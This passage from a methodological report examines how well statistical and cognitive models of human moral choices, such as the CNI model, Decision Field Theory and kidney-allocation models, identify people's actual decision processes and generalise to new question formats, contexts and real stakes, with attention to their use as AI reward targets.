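In the third experiment, 297 participants had to choose between acting and not acting, while 308 could also skip. Among people who chose to act in a conflict dilemma, those without a skip option were as likely to feel torn as confident. With a skip option, the share who felt confident was 12 percentage points larger than the share who felt torn. Among people who chose not to act, the confident share was larger by 17 points without a skip option and 27 points with one.

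The simplest explanation is that the least certain people skipped, which would leave a more certain group even if the option to skip made nobody more certain. A questionnaire without that option records answers from people who would rather not give one, and the data do not show which answers those are.

The CNI model also failed the predictive checks on the two-option answers, the format it was built for. The conflict model passed the check on average response rates in the three-option format, but still mispredicted how much people differ. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the conflict model had 14 parameters and the CNI model had five, and the two were fitted to different people's answers. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer distinguish between using the CNI model to measure answers and treating it as a theory of how people reach them. Their evidence about conflict counts mainly against the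 theory, but unequal values of $C$ and $N$ are a problem for measurement too.

### Using C and N as weights in a reward

Suppose a developer gave an AI system $C$ points for choosing the better outcome and $N$ points for following the norm. With the values from the first table, $C = 0.3$ and $N = 0.4$, the system would follow the norm in every conflict. But in the model, $N$ applies only to the 70% of answers that consequences do not determine, so consequences determine 30% of all answers and norms determine 28%.

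The two sides agreed that the order of $C$ and $N$ is arbitrary. If the developer puts $N$ first, the same four action rates give $N = 0.28$ and $C = 0.42$, and the system's behaviour reverses, so that it follows the consequences in every conflict.

The developer could avoid this by using the shares of answers, 0.30 and 0.28, as the weights, but that would not solve the problem of invariance. Suppose $C$ is 0.35 throughout, while $N$ is 0.45 for prohibitions and 0.61 for interventions, the same gap of 0.16 as in the first skip experiment. Norms then determine 29% of answers about prohibitions and 40% of answers about interventions. A single $N$ of 0.53 would put both shares at 34%, just below the 35% for consequences. A system trained with the single value would let a colleague kill the comatose patient to save five others, but one trained with separate values would intervene.

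The equations also don't depend on the number of lives at stake, so the developer's system would earn the same points for choosing the better outcome whether that saved one extra life or a hundred.

Rewarding inaction in proportion to $I$ would be risky too, because a high $I$ may only reflect weak norms in favour of intervening. A developer would at least need a study that let people decline to answer and gave separate estimates for each condition in which the system will act. For dilemmas that many people skip, the developer could train the system to ask a person instead of choosing.

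## Whether a different process would produce the same choices

The data used to fit a model like the CNI contain only people's answers, and quite different steps in thinking may have led to them. Researchers nonetheless often interpret the model's parameters as steps in a person's thinking. Model mimicry is the ability of one model to reproduce choices generated by a different process. When two models mimic each other closely, a good fit supports both, so a developer who trains a system on one has no particular reason to think it is the right one.

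### Two people who always agree

Suppose a questionnaire describes kidney patients by three yes/no features: has dependents, has a clean criminal record, and has waited a year for a kidney. Carla checks the features in that order, stops at the first one on which the patients differ, and picks the patient with the "yes". David gives 4 points for dependents, 2 for a clean record and 1 for the year's wait, and picks the patient with the higher total.

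David's points give the same answer as Carla's rule for all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. If only one patient has dependents, that patient leads by 4 points, and the other can make up at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the patients match on dependents but not on their records, the lead is 2 points, and the other can make up at most 1. If they differ only in waiting time, the single point for waiting time decides.

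Now suppose the waiting time ranges from 0 to 10 years, and each year adds one point. Both patients have a criminal record. Patient A has dependents and has waited one year, while patient B has no dependents and has waited eight. Carla picks A without looking at the waiting times. David gives A 5 points and B 8, so he picks B. The yes/no questionnaire could not have revealed this difference.

An additive model can still match Carla's choices on the longer scale if researchers refit it. With weights of 22 for dependents, 11 for a clean record and 1 for each year of waiting, ten years of waiting can't outweigh a clean record, and the two together can't outweigh dependents. Such weights exist whenever the features take whole-number values within fixed limits. Extending the scale therefore distinguishes Carla from David, but not from every additive model.

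The rate of slips could distinguish the two models. Suppose Carla picks the wrong patient 10% of the time, whatever the question. For the logistic rule to match this, a difference on any one feature has to produce a lead of 2.2. But then a patient who is ahead on dependents and behind on criminal record would be level with the other, and the model would predict a 50% chance of choosing either one, whereas Carla follows her rule 90% of the time. Two models can therefore predict the same usual answers but different rates of departure from them, which is another reason to repeat questions. In the ten-session kidney study, people changed their answers more often when the patients' scores were close, which a constant rate of slips would not produce.

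### Simulating answers from each rival

Researchers can measure mimicry before they collect any data. In model recovery, they simulate answers to the planned questionnaire from one model, fit every rival to those answers, and record which rival wins. They repeat this many times, taking each model in turn as the source. The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each model that produced answers and a column for each model that won. (The documentation of the CPM library, a software package, includes code for drawing one.) This example uses made-up figures:

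| Source of the simulated answers | Simple model wins | Flexible model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 60% | 40% |
| Flexible model | 5% | 95% |

The comparison almost always picks the flexible model when that model produced the answers. Even so, if both models were equally plausible beforehand, a win for the flexible model leaves a 30% chance that the simple model produced the answers (40 out of 135). A win for the simple model would be much stronger evidence, with an 8% chance that the flexible model produced them.

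The matrix shows how often a comparison goes wrong. Wagenmakers and colleagues went further in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004) and used simulations to make the comparison itself, a method called parametric bootstrap cross-fitting. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, set out the steps:

1. Choose parameter values for model A and simulate a data set from them.
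2. Fit both A and B to the simulated data, and record the difference in fit.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Do the same with B as the source.
5. Select the model whose simulations make the difference found in the real data more probable.

Suppose a flexible model fits people's real answers better than a simple one by 2 points of log-likelihood. When answers are simulated from the simple model, the flexible model typically fits them better by 3 points, because it also fits the noise. When answers are simulated from the flexible model, the difference is typically 15 points. The observed difference of 2 is much closer to what the simple model would produce, so the researchers should choose the simple model even though it fits the real answers slightly worse.

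The parameter values in step 1 can come from fitting the model to resampled versions of the real data, or from a range fixed in advance. Schultheis and Naidu compared the two approaches on three equations for how memory fades, in 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other conditions. Values based on the data rarely did better than picking the best-fitting model and often did worse. Values from a fixed range did consistently better. However, the test favoured the fixed range, because they drew the true parameter values from the same range, with the same uniform distribution. Researchers studying real people don't know the true distribution.

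Landscaping uses the same simulations to judge a study's design. *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data* (Navarro, Pitt and Myung, 2004) plots each simulated data set as a point, with the fit of the model that produced it on one axis and the fit of its rival on the other. If the points lie close to the diagonal, the rival can fit almost anything the source model produces. Researchers can add the real data to the plot later. If they fall far from the simulations of both models, neither model is a good account, even if one fits better than the other.

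One model can often mimic another better than the other can mimic it. Navarro and colleagues compared four forgetting curves using the designs of published memory experiments. In one design, a curve built from several exponentials fitted data from a hyperbolic curve almost as well as the hyperbolic curve did, with an average shortfall of 4.5 points of log-likelihood. The hyperbolic curve fitted data from the multi-exponential curve less well, with a shortfall of 23.5. An experiment with that design could tell the two apart only if memory followed the more flexible multi-exponential curve, and even then only if the data fell in the right region.

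More trials made the curves much easier to tell apart. In two designs that each tested memory after six delays, the hyperbolic curve fit its rival's data worse than the rival did, by 3.9 points with 280 trials and by 94 with 1,728. Of the 25 designs, 12 offered little chance of separating any of the four curves. Researchers had published the experiments anyway, and 70% to 81% of the 77 real data sets were compatible with both curves in a pair, depending on the pair. A landscape drawn beforehand would have shown which experiments were too small.

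More trials help tell models apart only if the models make different predictions for those trials. Carla and David could answer the yes/no questionnaire a thousand times, and their answers would differ only by mistake.

### Asking the questions that divide the rivals

To see how much the choice of questions matters, suppose Carla's rule and David's points are the only candidates, and each person makes a mistake on 10% of questions. Only questions where the two models predict different answers can help identify who answered. The table shows the results for a 60-question survey.

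| Questions on which the models disagree | Surveys traced to the right person | Accuracy of the right model | Accuracy of the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 83.3% |

A single question on which the two models disagree is nearly enough to tell them apart, though it lowers the wrong model's average accuracy by little more than one point. A developer who saw scores of 90% and 88.7% might reasonably call the models equivalent. But if the system then mostly handled cases like that question, the wrong model would be right only 10% of the time.

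To find such questions, researchers can list every possible pair of patients, have each fitted model predict the answers, and choose the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Because real models have adjustable weights, researchers should check the predictions under all plausible weights, not only the best-fitting ones. Otherwise, a model may predict an answer incorrectly but fit it after its weights are adjusted, as the additive model did with weights of 22, 11 and 1.

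The most useful sets of questions draw answers that no set of weights can fit. A respondent might prefer a patient with any dependents to a patient with none, but ignore the exact number and compare life years when both patients have some. This respondent would give the kidney to a patient with one dependent and 10 life years over a patient with none and 12, and to a patient with one dependent and 11 life years over a patient with two and 10. To fit both answers, a linear model would have to give a dependent more weight than two life years and also less weight than one. Two questions are therefore enough to rule out every set of weights, if the person answers them reliably.

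### A deliberation model that choices cannot pin down

Decision Field Theory describes the course of a decision in some detail. A person's attention moves from feature to feature, and at each step the feature in focus pushes the person towards whichever option does better on it:

$$P_t = S\,P_{t-1} + V_t$$

Here $P_t$ holds the person's preferences after $t$ steps, $V_t$ is the latest push plus random noise, and $S$ determines how much of the earlier preference carries over. One parameter in $S$ measures how quickly the person forgets earlier steps. Another, called sensitivity, determines how quickly the options' influence on each other weakens as they become less alike. When deliberation ends, the person picks the option with the highest preference. This seems a natural way to describe someone torn over a moral dilemma.

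Szép proved that in several cases the theory gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a probit model, which is the additive model with bell-curve noise instead of the logistic rule. This probit model is unusual only in that its noise varies from question to question. The two are equivalent when deliberation lasts a single step, when memory is perfect, when sensitivity is very high, and whenever there are only two options, provided the person starts without a preference. The two-option case includes every pairwise comparison in the kidney studies. In these cases, researchers can describe the same answers as the result of wandering attention or of weighted sums with uneven noise.

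Even within the theory, different mental processes can be indistinguishable. Suppose sensitivity is very high and a person loses a fraction $\varphi$ of the earlier preference at each of $t$ steps. That person's choice probabilities are the same as those of somebody with perfect memory who deliberates for

$$T = \frac{(2-\varphi)\left(1-(1-\varphi)^t\right)}{\varphi\left(1+(1-\varphi)^t\right)}$$

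steps. Szép applied this to a published model of travel choices, which had estimated about 112 steps and a loss of 18% per step. The formula gives an equivalent of about ten steps with perfect memory, and Szép confirmed that the choice probabilities were the same for almost the whole data set. A psychologist could tell either story about these travellers, and no number of extra choices of the same kind would show which was true.

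Szép also tested the full theory by simulating 100 sets of choices with two options and 100 with three, then fitting the theory to each set. The estimates show which parts of the model the choices can reveal:

| Parameter | Two options: true value | Average estimate | Three options: true value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory loss | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
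| Importance of a feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The choices were enough to estimate how much the simulated people cared about a feature, but the estimates of how they deliberated were badly wrong. Some of the error may come from the fitting procedure. Szép fitted each data set from 200 starting points but then used a random successful attempt instead of the one with the best fit, so some of the results probably came from searches that had stopped too early. The proofs of equivalence don't depend on the simulations.

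Researchers can make the theory identifiable by adding an assumption, such as that people have perfect memory or that they deliberate until their preferences settle. But each assumption implies a different account of the person's thinking, and the choices alone can't show which account is right. Szép recommends collecting evidence on attention and decision times if the goal is to interpret the process. This could be worth the effort in moral research, because Szép cites evidence that people tend to follow rules when they decide quickly and give more weight to consequences when they decide slowly. If a model represents long deliberation as good memory, it could mispredict what people would choose with more time.

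### What accuracy shows about kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues compared several kinds of model on real moral choices from the ten-session kidney study. The 15 participants in Study One gave an average of 383 usable answers each, and the 40 in Study Two gave an average of 330. They fitted every model separately to each participant and tested it on held-out answers. They also simulated five people who followed simple rules. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models.

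| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |
| Random forest | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Drift-diffusion | .89 | .88 | n/a |
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Two-stage model | .90 | .90 | .89 |

A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, represents thinking very differently from drift-diffusion or logistic regression. Yet all the models in the table scored between .83 and .90 in Study One. The two-stage model, which Cousins and colleagues designed to resemble human decision-making, did no better than logistic regression in that study.

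The questionnaire explains some of this. Each of the four features in Study One had only three evenly spaced values, such as zero, one or two dependents. For all 3,240 possible pairs of patients, weights in the ratio 27:9:3:1 give the same choices as a rule that checks the features in order. If some participants decided as Carla does, logistic regression could have predicted their usual answers perfectly.

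The two-stage model assumes that people first edit the information and then compare the results:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k \left[h_k(A_k) - h_k(B_k)\right]\right)$$

The editing function $h_k$ turns the value of feature $k$ into a score, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. If every $h_k$ is a straight line and $\sigma$ is logistic, this is the ordinary additive model. But $h_k$ can take the same value for one dependent as for two, which represents a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. In a more flexible version, one feature can change the editing functions of the others, so that life years might count only for patients without dependents.

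Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice:

- Swapping the order of the options does not change the choice probabilities.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option exists that produces that probability.
- The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.

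The first three axioms imply that each option has a single score and that only the difference between two options' scores determines how often one beats the other. With the logistic curve, for example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The last axiom splits the score into a separate part for each feature. Cousins and colleagues relax it in the version with interactions. The third axiom strictly requires infinitely many options, but Study One had only 81 possible patients, so the proof applies to an idealised version of the task.

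The simulated people test the model better because their true rules are known. One of them, DM1, gave a point to the patient with more life years to gain, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. The two-stage model predicted DM1's choices with an accuracy of .76, compared with .74 for logistic regression and .68 for a decision tree. Its editing functions also showed the jumps at one dependent and after six years, which the other two models did not show.

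An accuracy gain of two percentage points is small, but the noise in DM1's choices limits how large it could be. Even someone who knew DM1's rules exactly would be right only half the time when the patients were tied on points and 84% of the time when one led by a single point. More importantly, the two-stage model found the right thresholds, while logistic regression missed them despite having almost the same accuracy.

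The two-stage model did not beat the logistic model and the neural network for the simulated person who simply counted how many features favoured each patient. The axioms suggest a reason. Consider three patients:

| Patient | Dependents | Decades gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If people choose the patient favored by more features, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two features to one. Like any model that gives each patient a single score, the two-stage model can't reproduce this cycle. Cousins and colleagues also required every editing function either to rise throughout or to fall throughout, so the model can't prefer normal weight to both underweight and obesity.

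The researchers also applied the two-stage model to real participants. One person in Study One, P4, appeared to ignore past crimes, to treat any number of dependents as roughly equal, and to consider life years only when a patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted P4's choices with an accuracy of .78, compared with .76 for logistic regression. The model is a plausible account of how P4 chose, but P4's true rule is unknown, unlike DM1's, and the two-point difference is smaller than the reported variation in either score. P4 would have to answer new questions for which the two models predict different choices before anyone could be confident in this account.

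### Asking people how they decide

Researchers can also ask people how they choose. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public online about kidney allocation, and the participants explained their choices between pairs of patients. Half described using thresholds or otherwise treating a feature non-linearly. Some narrowed the features down to a few that mattered to them, and others gave each patient points. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients.

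These accounts suggest rival models that researchers might not have thought to test. They also make it doubtful that a single linear model, however accurate, describes how everybody decides. But 20 people are too few to show how common each strategy is, and the diagram of how participants decide covers only those whose strategies the researchers could state clearly as rules.

People may also be wrong about how they made their decisions. Someone who chose on impulse can still give an interviewer a sensible reason. Having to explain each choice may lead people to decide more systematically than they would in a survey, and the four who changed their opinions may have done so because of the conversation. Cousins and colleagues based their simulated people on strategies from these interviews. Their success with DM1 therefore shows that the two-stage model can detect such thresholds where they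 exist, but not that the people interviewed used them.

Researchers can test what people say against what they choose. A participant who claims to care only whether a patient has dependents should have no consistent preference between a patient with one dependent and an otherwise identical patient with four. If the participant nearly always picks the patient with four, the stated rule is wrong or incomplete. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a good model should keep people's considered rules and leave out noise in how they apply them, which makes it more important to check whether people actually use the rules they state.

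### When the process matters

If two models predict the same choice in every case a system will face, the developer can train on either. The kidney-exchange study that scored eight patient profiles comes close to this, because its patients had three yes/no features, like the patients Carla and David compared. An algorithm that only broke ties between those profiles would need the right order, and it wouldn't matter whether people reached that order by adding points or by checking features in turn.

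Few proposed uses are so restricted. A hospital's patients, for example, would vary widely in waiting times and life years. Developers can estimate the risk by running the rival models on a realistic sample of future cases and counting how often their choices differ. The cases where they differ, perhaps 5% of the sample, are the ones to put to people next. If there are none, further research into the process would do little to improve the system's choices.

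This check covers only the rival processes that someone has thought of. It also assumes that people will decide the same way when the system is in use. A model of the true process might predict how choices change under time pressure or when people have more information, but a model that merely matches the survey gives no basis for predicting either.

Cousins and colleagues give another reason to care about process, which would apply even if the predictions always agreed. They argue that people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions as a person would. One participant in the kidney interviews objected that such systems "don't think like a human". On the yes/no questionnaire, Carla could tell a patient that the kidney went to someone with dependents, while David would have to explain a difference in total points. A patient might accept only one of these reasons, although the decision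 is the same.

This demand is reasonable, but a model that is easy to read does not necessarily meet it. Logistic regression gives a clear explanation of every choice DM1 made, but the explanation omits the thresholds DM1 used. A developer who wants a system to give people's own reasons needs evidence that people decide the way the model does, even if the model's reasons sound human. That evidence can come from questions on which rival models disagree or from data on how the decision unfolds.

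## Predicting moral choices in new situations

A model that captures how people decide should keep predicting their choices when the questions change. The kidney models predicted held-out answers with 90% accuracy, but those answers came from the same survey, so the result is weak evidence that the models would keep predicting people's choices if the questions changed.

### What each test supports

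Researchers can make a test harder by changing something between the answers they fit a model to and the answers it predicts. The table lists seven such changes, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What changes | Example with kidney patients | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Held-out answers from the same person | Filling gaps in that person's questionnaire |
| People | Respondents who gave none of the training answers | Predicting others from the same population |
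| Items | Pairs of patients that nobody judged in the training data | Answering other questions built the same way |
| Feature values | Patients with six dependents, after training on zero to two | Using the model as far as the values tested |
| Wording or response format | Rating each patient instead of choosing between two | Treating the weights as more than a product of the question |
| Task | Dividing a budget between clinics | Using the weights for other decisions about the same values |
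| Stakes | A choice that really affects someone | Predicting what people do as well as what they say they would do |

Splitting the answers at random into training and test sets can be a weaker test than it seems, because the same question can appear in both sets. Both kidney studies repeated some pairs of patients, so this overlap will occur unless the researchers keep every presentation of a pair in the same set. Some models also cannot be used for harder tests, such as predicting choices about new profiles. The eight profile scores from Freedman and colleagues, for instance, give no prediction for a ninth profile.

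The order is only approximate, and success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. An experiment with real stakes but ordinary patients wouldn't test the model's predictions about patients with six dependents. Developers should work out how the system's cases will differ from those in the questionnaire, and test the model on cases that combine those differences.

### From two dependents to six

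Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents, however many, and chooses by the logistic rule with $\beta = 1$. A researcher asks this person to compare patients who differ only in dependents, using the first three comparisons in the table equally often. If the researcher fits a linear model to many answers, the best-fitting weight is 0.49 points per dependent.

| Dependents | Person picks the patient with more | Linear model's prediction |
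|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 0 or 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 62% |
| 0 or 6 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 or 6 | 50% | 92% |

On the first three comparisons, the linear model always predicts that the person will choose the patient with more dependents. This is right 65% of the time, and no model could be more accurate, because the person chooses inconsistently. The linear model's error would show up in held-out likelihood but not in held-out accuracy.

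The error matters most when the patient with more dependents is worse off on another feature. Suppose a life year is worth 0.1 points to this person, and the model has learned that weight correctly. Patient A has six dependents and would gain 10 years, while patient B has one dependent and would gain 25. The person counts six dependents the same as one, so B leads by 1.5 points and A has an 18% chance of getting the kidney. The model gives A 2.45 points for the five extra dependents and predicts a 72% chance.

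A threshold model would get this right, but only because the example specifies the person's rule in advance. Someone else might treat one and two dependents alike but still choose differently when there are six. Both people would give the same answers about zero to two dependents, so a researcher who needs predictions about six has to ask about six. Asking about such cases is more urgent if the score will serve as a reward, because a system that searches for high scores will tend to find extreme cases.

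### The generalisation criterion

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, turned this kind of test into a formal procedure, building on a suggestion that Mosier made in 1951:

1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration design and a generalisation design.
2. Estimate each model's parameters from the calibration design alone.
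3. Check that the estimates are precise, and redesign the study if they are not.
4. Freeze the parameters, compute each model's predictions for the generalisation design, and check that the models disagree.
5. Choose the model whose predictions are closest to the new answers.

For models $a$ and $b$, the comparison is

$$g = D\left[Q_a(X_2, \hat\theta_a),\, S_2\right] - D\left[Q_b(X_2, \hat\theta_b),\, S_2\right]$$

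Here $X_2$ is the new design, $S_2$ is the set of answers to it, and $\hat\theta$ is the frozen parameters. $Q$ gives the model's predictions, and $D$ measures their error, for example by negative log-likelihood. If $g$ is positive, model $b$ has the lower error.

In cross-validation, the training and test answers come from the same study design. As the sample grows, the two sets of answers become nearly identical, so the test provides almost no information beyond the original fit and tends to favour the most flexible model.

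Busemeyer and Wang demonstrated the difference with simulated choices between gambles. They generated the choices from a version of Decision Field Theory that had been fitted to students' real choices. In this version, people choose less consistently when the possible outcomes vary more. Busemeyer and Wang calibrated three models on 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then used them to predict choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs. Both columns of scores compare each model with the true one, and lower is better.

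| Model | Parameters | Calibration (AIC) | Large payoffs (G²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Flexible, ignores variability | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Includes variability, wrong about the value of money | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The flexible model did best in the calibration stage but then did worse than the one-parameter model, because it had learned a pattern that held only for the payoffs in its training data. A larger sample would not have prevented this, since each condition already had 2,000 simulated choices. The problem is a form of dataset bias, in which a model learns a pattern that is peculiar to one collection of answers and does not hold for people in general. The same could happen to a neural network trained on a single moral survey, if the survey covers a narrow range of cases or includes careless respondents.

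The example is an easy case for the criterion because one of the candidates contained the principle that generated the data. In practice, all the candidates may lack that principle.

### Why freezing the parameters is stricter

Researchers could instead fit one set of parameters to both designs together. In the dependents example, suppose they compare patients with zero, one, two and six dependents in every combination. The best linear weight falls from 0.49 to 0.10, and the predictions for the last two rows of the table change from 95% and 92% to 65% and 63%. The new predictions are much closer to the truth, although the model is still linear. The new weight compensates for part of the model's error but makes the prediction for zero against one worse.

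In another simulation, Busemeyer and Wang modelled how a customer's chance of buying a product rises with its value to them. A fifth-order polynomial fitted to the whole range of values came very close to the true curve. But when they fitted it to only the middle fifth of the range, it predicted that, above a certain value, customers would become less likely to buy a product as its value rose.

Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, argue that generalisation tests can be stronger than joint fitting because they are sensitive to misspecification as well as to failures of invariance. This also makes a failed test harder to interpret, because the person's weights may have changed between designs or the model may have had the wrong form.

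Freezing every parameter can be too strict, because people might answer more carelessly in a longer survey without changing what they value. Busemeyer and Wang let researchers re-estimate some parameters in the new design, as long as they re-estimate the same number for every model. Re-estimating only $\beta$ would allow for carelessness while still testing the weights.

### The same dilemma in a different format

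Changing the response format leaves the facts of a dilemma unchanged, so a person with fixed values should give equivalent answers. Landy, Lemli and colleagues tested this in *Moral preference reversals* (2024), in six studies with 719 participants. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person through an intervening mechanism to save a few.

In a matching task, participants fill in a missing number to make two acts equally right. Suppose the indirect killing saves five people, and a participant answers that the direct killing would have to save 40. This implies that killing directly to save 100 is better than killing indirectly to save five. The next table shows how often participants favoured the direct killing that saved 100, either explicitly or by implication. The figures come from *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial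 Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster on the project.

| Participants | Choosing | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 online workers | 60% | n/a | 92% |
| 93 online workers | n/a | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, tested twice | 54% | 52% | 86% |

The same students did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in another, about two weeks apart, so differences between people can't explain the gap. Ordinary inconsistency is also a poor explanation, because the answers moved strongly in one direction. The average in every format was above half, so a model that predicted only the majority view might still work when the format changed, but a model of how many lives outweigh direct violence would not.

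People's moral ratings also change when they see the options together. Among 305 people, those who saw only one kind of killing rated the rightness of direct killing at 0.13 on average and indirect killing at 1.32. Those who saw both rated them at 0.59 and 0.50. These ratings are clearer evidence that the large gap disappears than that it reverses.

Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) found a related effect with two trolley problems. Most people approve of switching the trolley onto a track with one person, but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Participants who considered both cases together tended to approve of acting in both or in neither. A model fitted to judgements of each case alone would learn a distinction that many people drop when they compare the two.

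The effect also appears outside violent dilemmas. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), Lemli and Landy asked 500 people across three studies about cancer treatments that differed in survival and suffering. People gave survival more priority when matching than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw treatments side by side than one after another. A common explanation is that matching forces people to trade numbers against each other, while choosing lets them decide by whatever seems most important. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?* (2024), Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues also found reversals between formats when they asked 115 people how strongly they believed that an act was forbidden, that it was permissible, and that it was required.

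Choosing and rating gave the students similar results, which is mildly reassuring for developers because both are common ways to collect training data. Side-by-side comparison is a bigger worry because a reward model learns from pairs but can later score a single output, which people might have judged differently on its own. Researchers can run a similar check on language models fitted to human answers by rewording the questions.

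### Mice, money and electric shocks

Surveys about life and death are nearly always hypothetical. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, therefore gave 192 students what looked like a real choice. An experimenter said that five mice in one cage would get a painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

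Of the people who made the choice for real, 16% left the shock on the five mice, compared with 34% of those who imagined the choice. A model fitted to the imagined choices would have correctly predicted what most people did for real but overestimated the share who left the shock on the five mice by 18 percentage points.

Predicting which students would refuse was harder. All the students had rated the sacrificial option in ten hypothetical dilemmas about people. These ratings predicted answers to the hypothetical mouse dilemma, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt. The stakes may not have seemed entirely real to the students. Afterwards, they rated their certainty that no shock would come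 at 55% on average, but excluding the most sceptical didn't change the results.

In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* (2019), Plunkett and Greene objected that the students had also rated the option of not intervening. Subtracting one rating from the other gave an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice, just short of statistical significance, and a Bayes factor that favoured neither hypothesis. They also argued that trolley dilemmas need not predict behaviour because they are tools for studying mental processes, but that defence doesn't extend to a training target.

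A commentary by Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was too small for that test. They rejected the subtracted ratings, partly because the two sets of ratings varied by different amounts. The mouse study therefore can't rule out a modest link between hypothetical answers and real choices.

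Later work found a connection between hypothetical answers and real choices. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues ran two studies in which 794 participants had to choose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Hypothetical answers predicted the choices "moderately", according to the paper, while Bostyn's essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* calls the connection "only very modest".

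Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, had 301 participants decide whose $1 bonuses to destroy in a version of the trolley problem. Their answers to hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier were statistically significant predictors of their choices. But about 80% of the participants came from the extremes of an earlier personality measure, which could make the link look stronger than it would be in a typical sample. The stakes were also far lower than in a decision about a kidney.

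### A model that learns contexts

Some researchers try to build context into the model. In *Morality is Contextual* (December 2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues present a system called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, such as stealing, euthanasia and lying for self-interest. Each of 101 people judged a share of the scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 answers.

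For each kind of action, COMETH groups scenarios that received a similar mix of answers and treats each group as a moral context. A language model then lists features that scenarios in a group share, such as "food for family" for some thefts. COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a held-out scenario to a group. It then predicts that group's most common answer.

The groups' most common answers matched the majority judgement in 78% to 98% of scenarios, depending on the action, as expected, because the judgements determined the groups. On held-out scenarios, the average match rate was 55% to 63%, depending on the language model and prompt. The rate was above 80% for killing to protect someone, but only 22% to 38% for lying out of self-interest, where random guessing among three answers would score about 33%.

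Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH's score is about twice the 30% that language models achieved when asked for a judgement directly. The scores in their appendix table average 44%, apparently because the table counts many answers in the wrong format as correct; subtracting those gives about 30%. The largest language model, Qwen 80B, always used the right format and scored about 45% alone and 59% with COMETH, which is a useful gain but much less than double.

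Even these held-out scores may be too high, because the researchers seem to have used all the scenarios to form the groups and list their features before holding any out. The test also covers only new scenarios involving the same six actions. COMETH learns its contexts separately for each action, so it would need human judgements about a seventh action before it could predict anything about it.

### Whether the model failed or the values changed

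A defender of a failed model could argue that it described people's values correctly, but that those values depend on context. The human shock experiment supports this well. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the pain more equally. Someone who shocks the single person first and the pair second may be applying the same principle of fairness both times. The model would then have failed because it didn't account for who had already suffered.

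The reply is less convincing when the format of the question changes. The patients' prospects are the same whether people choose between two cancer treatments or fill in a missing survival figure, and Lemli and Landy regard the reversals as a bias. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot. If so, there may have been no settled value for the model to learn.

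Refitting the model in the new context is one way to test the reply, but it can mislead. If the refitted model predicts held-out answers well with different weights, the values seem to have changed. Suppose, however, that the new context includes only patients with four to six dependents. For the person who gives one point for having any dependents, a refitted linear model would give dependents a weight of zero and predict perfectly. The researcher would conclude that the person had stopped caring about dependents, even though the person's rule had not changed.

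Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking some of the same questions in both contexts. If the answers to these repeated questions stay the same while the frozen model fails on the new questions, the model has the wrong form. If the repeated answers change more than they do in an ordinary retest, the context is affecting people's choices. Both can happen at once, so researchers need enough repeated questions to measure each effect.

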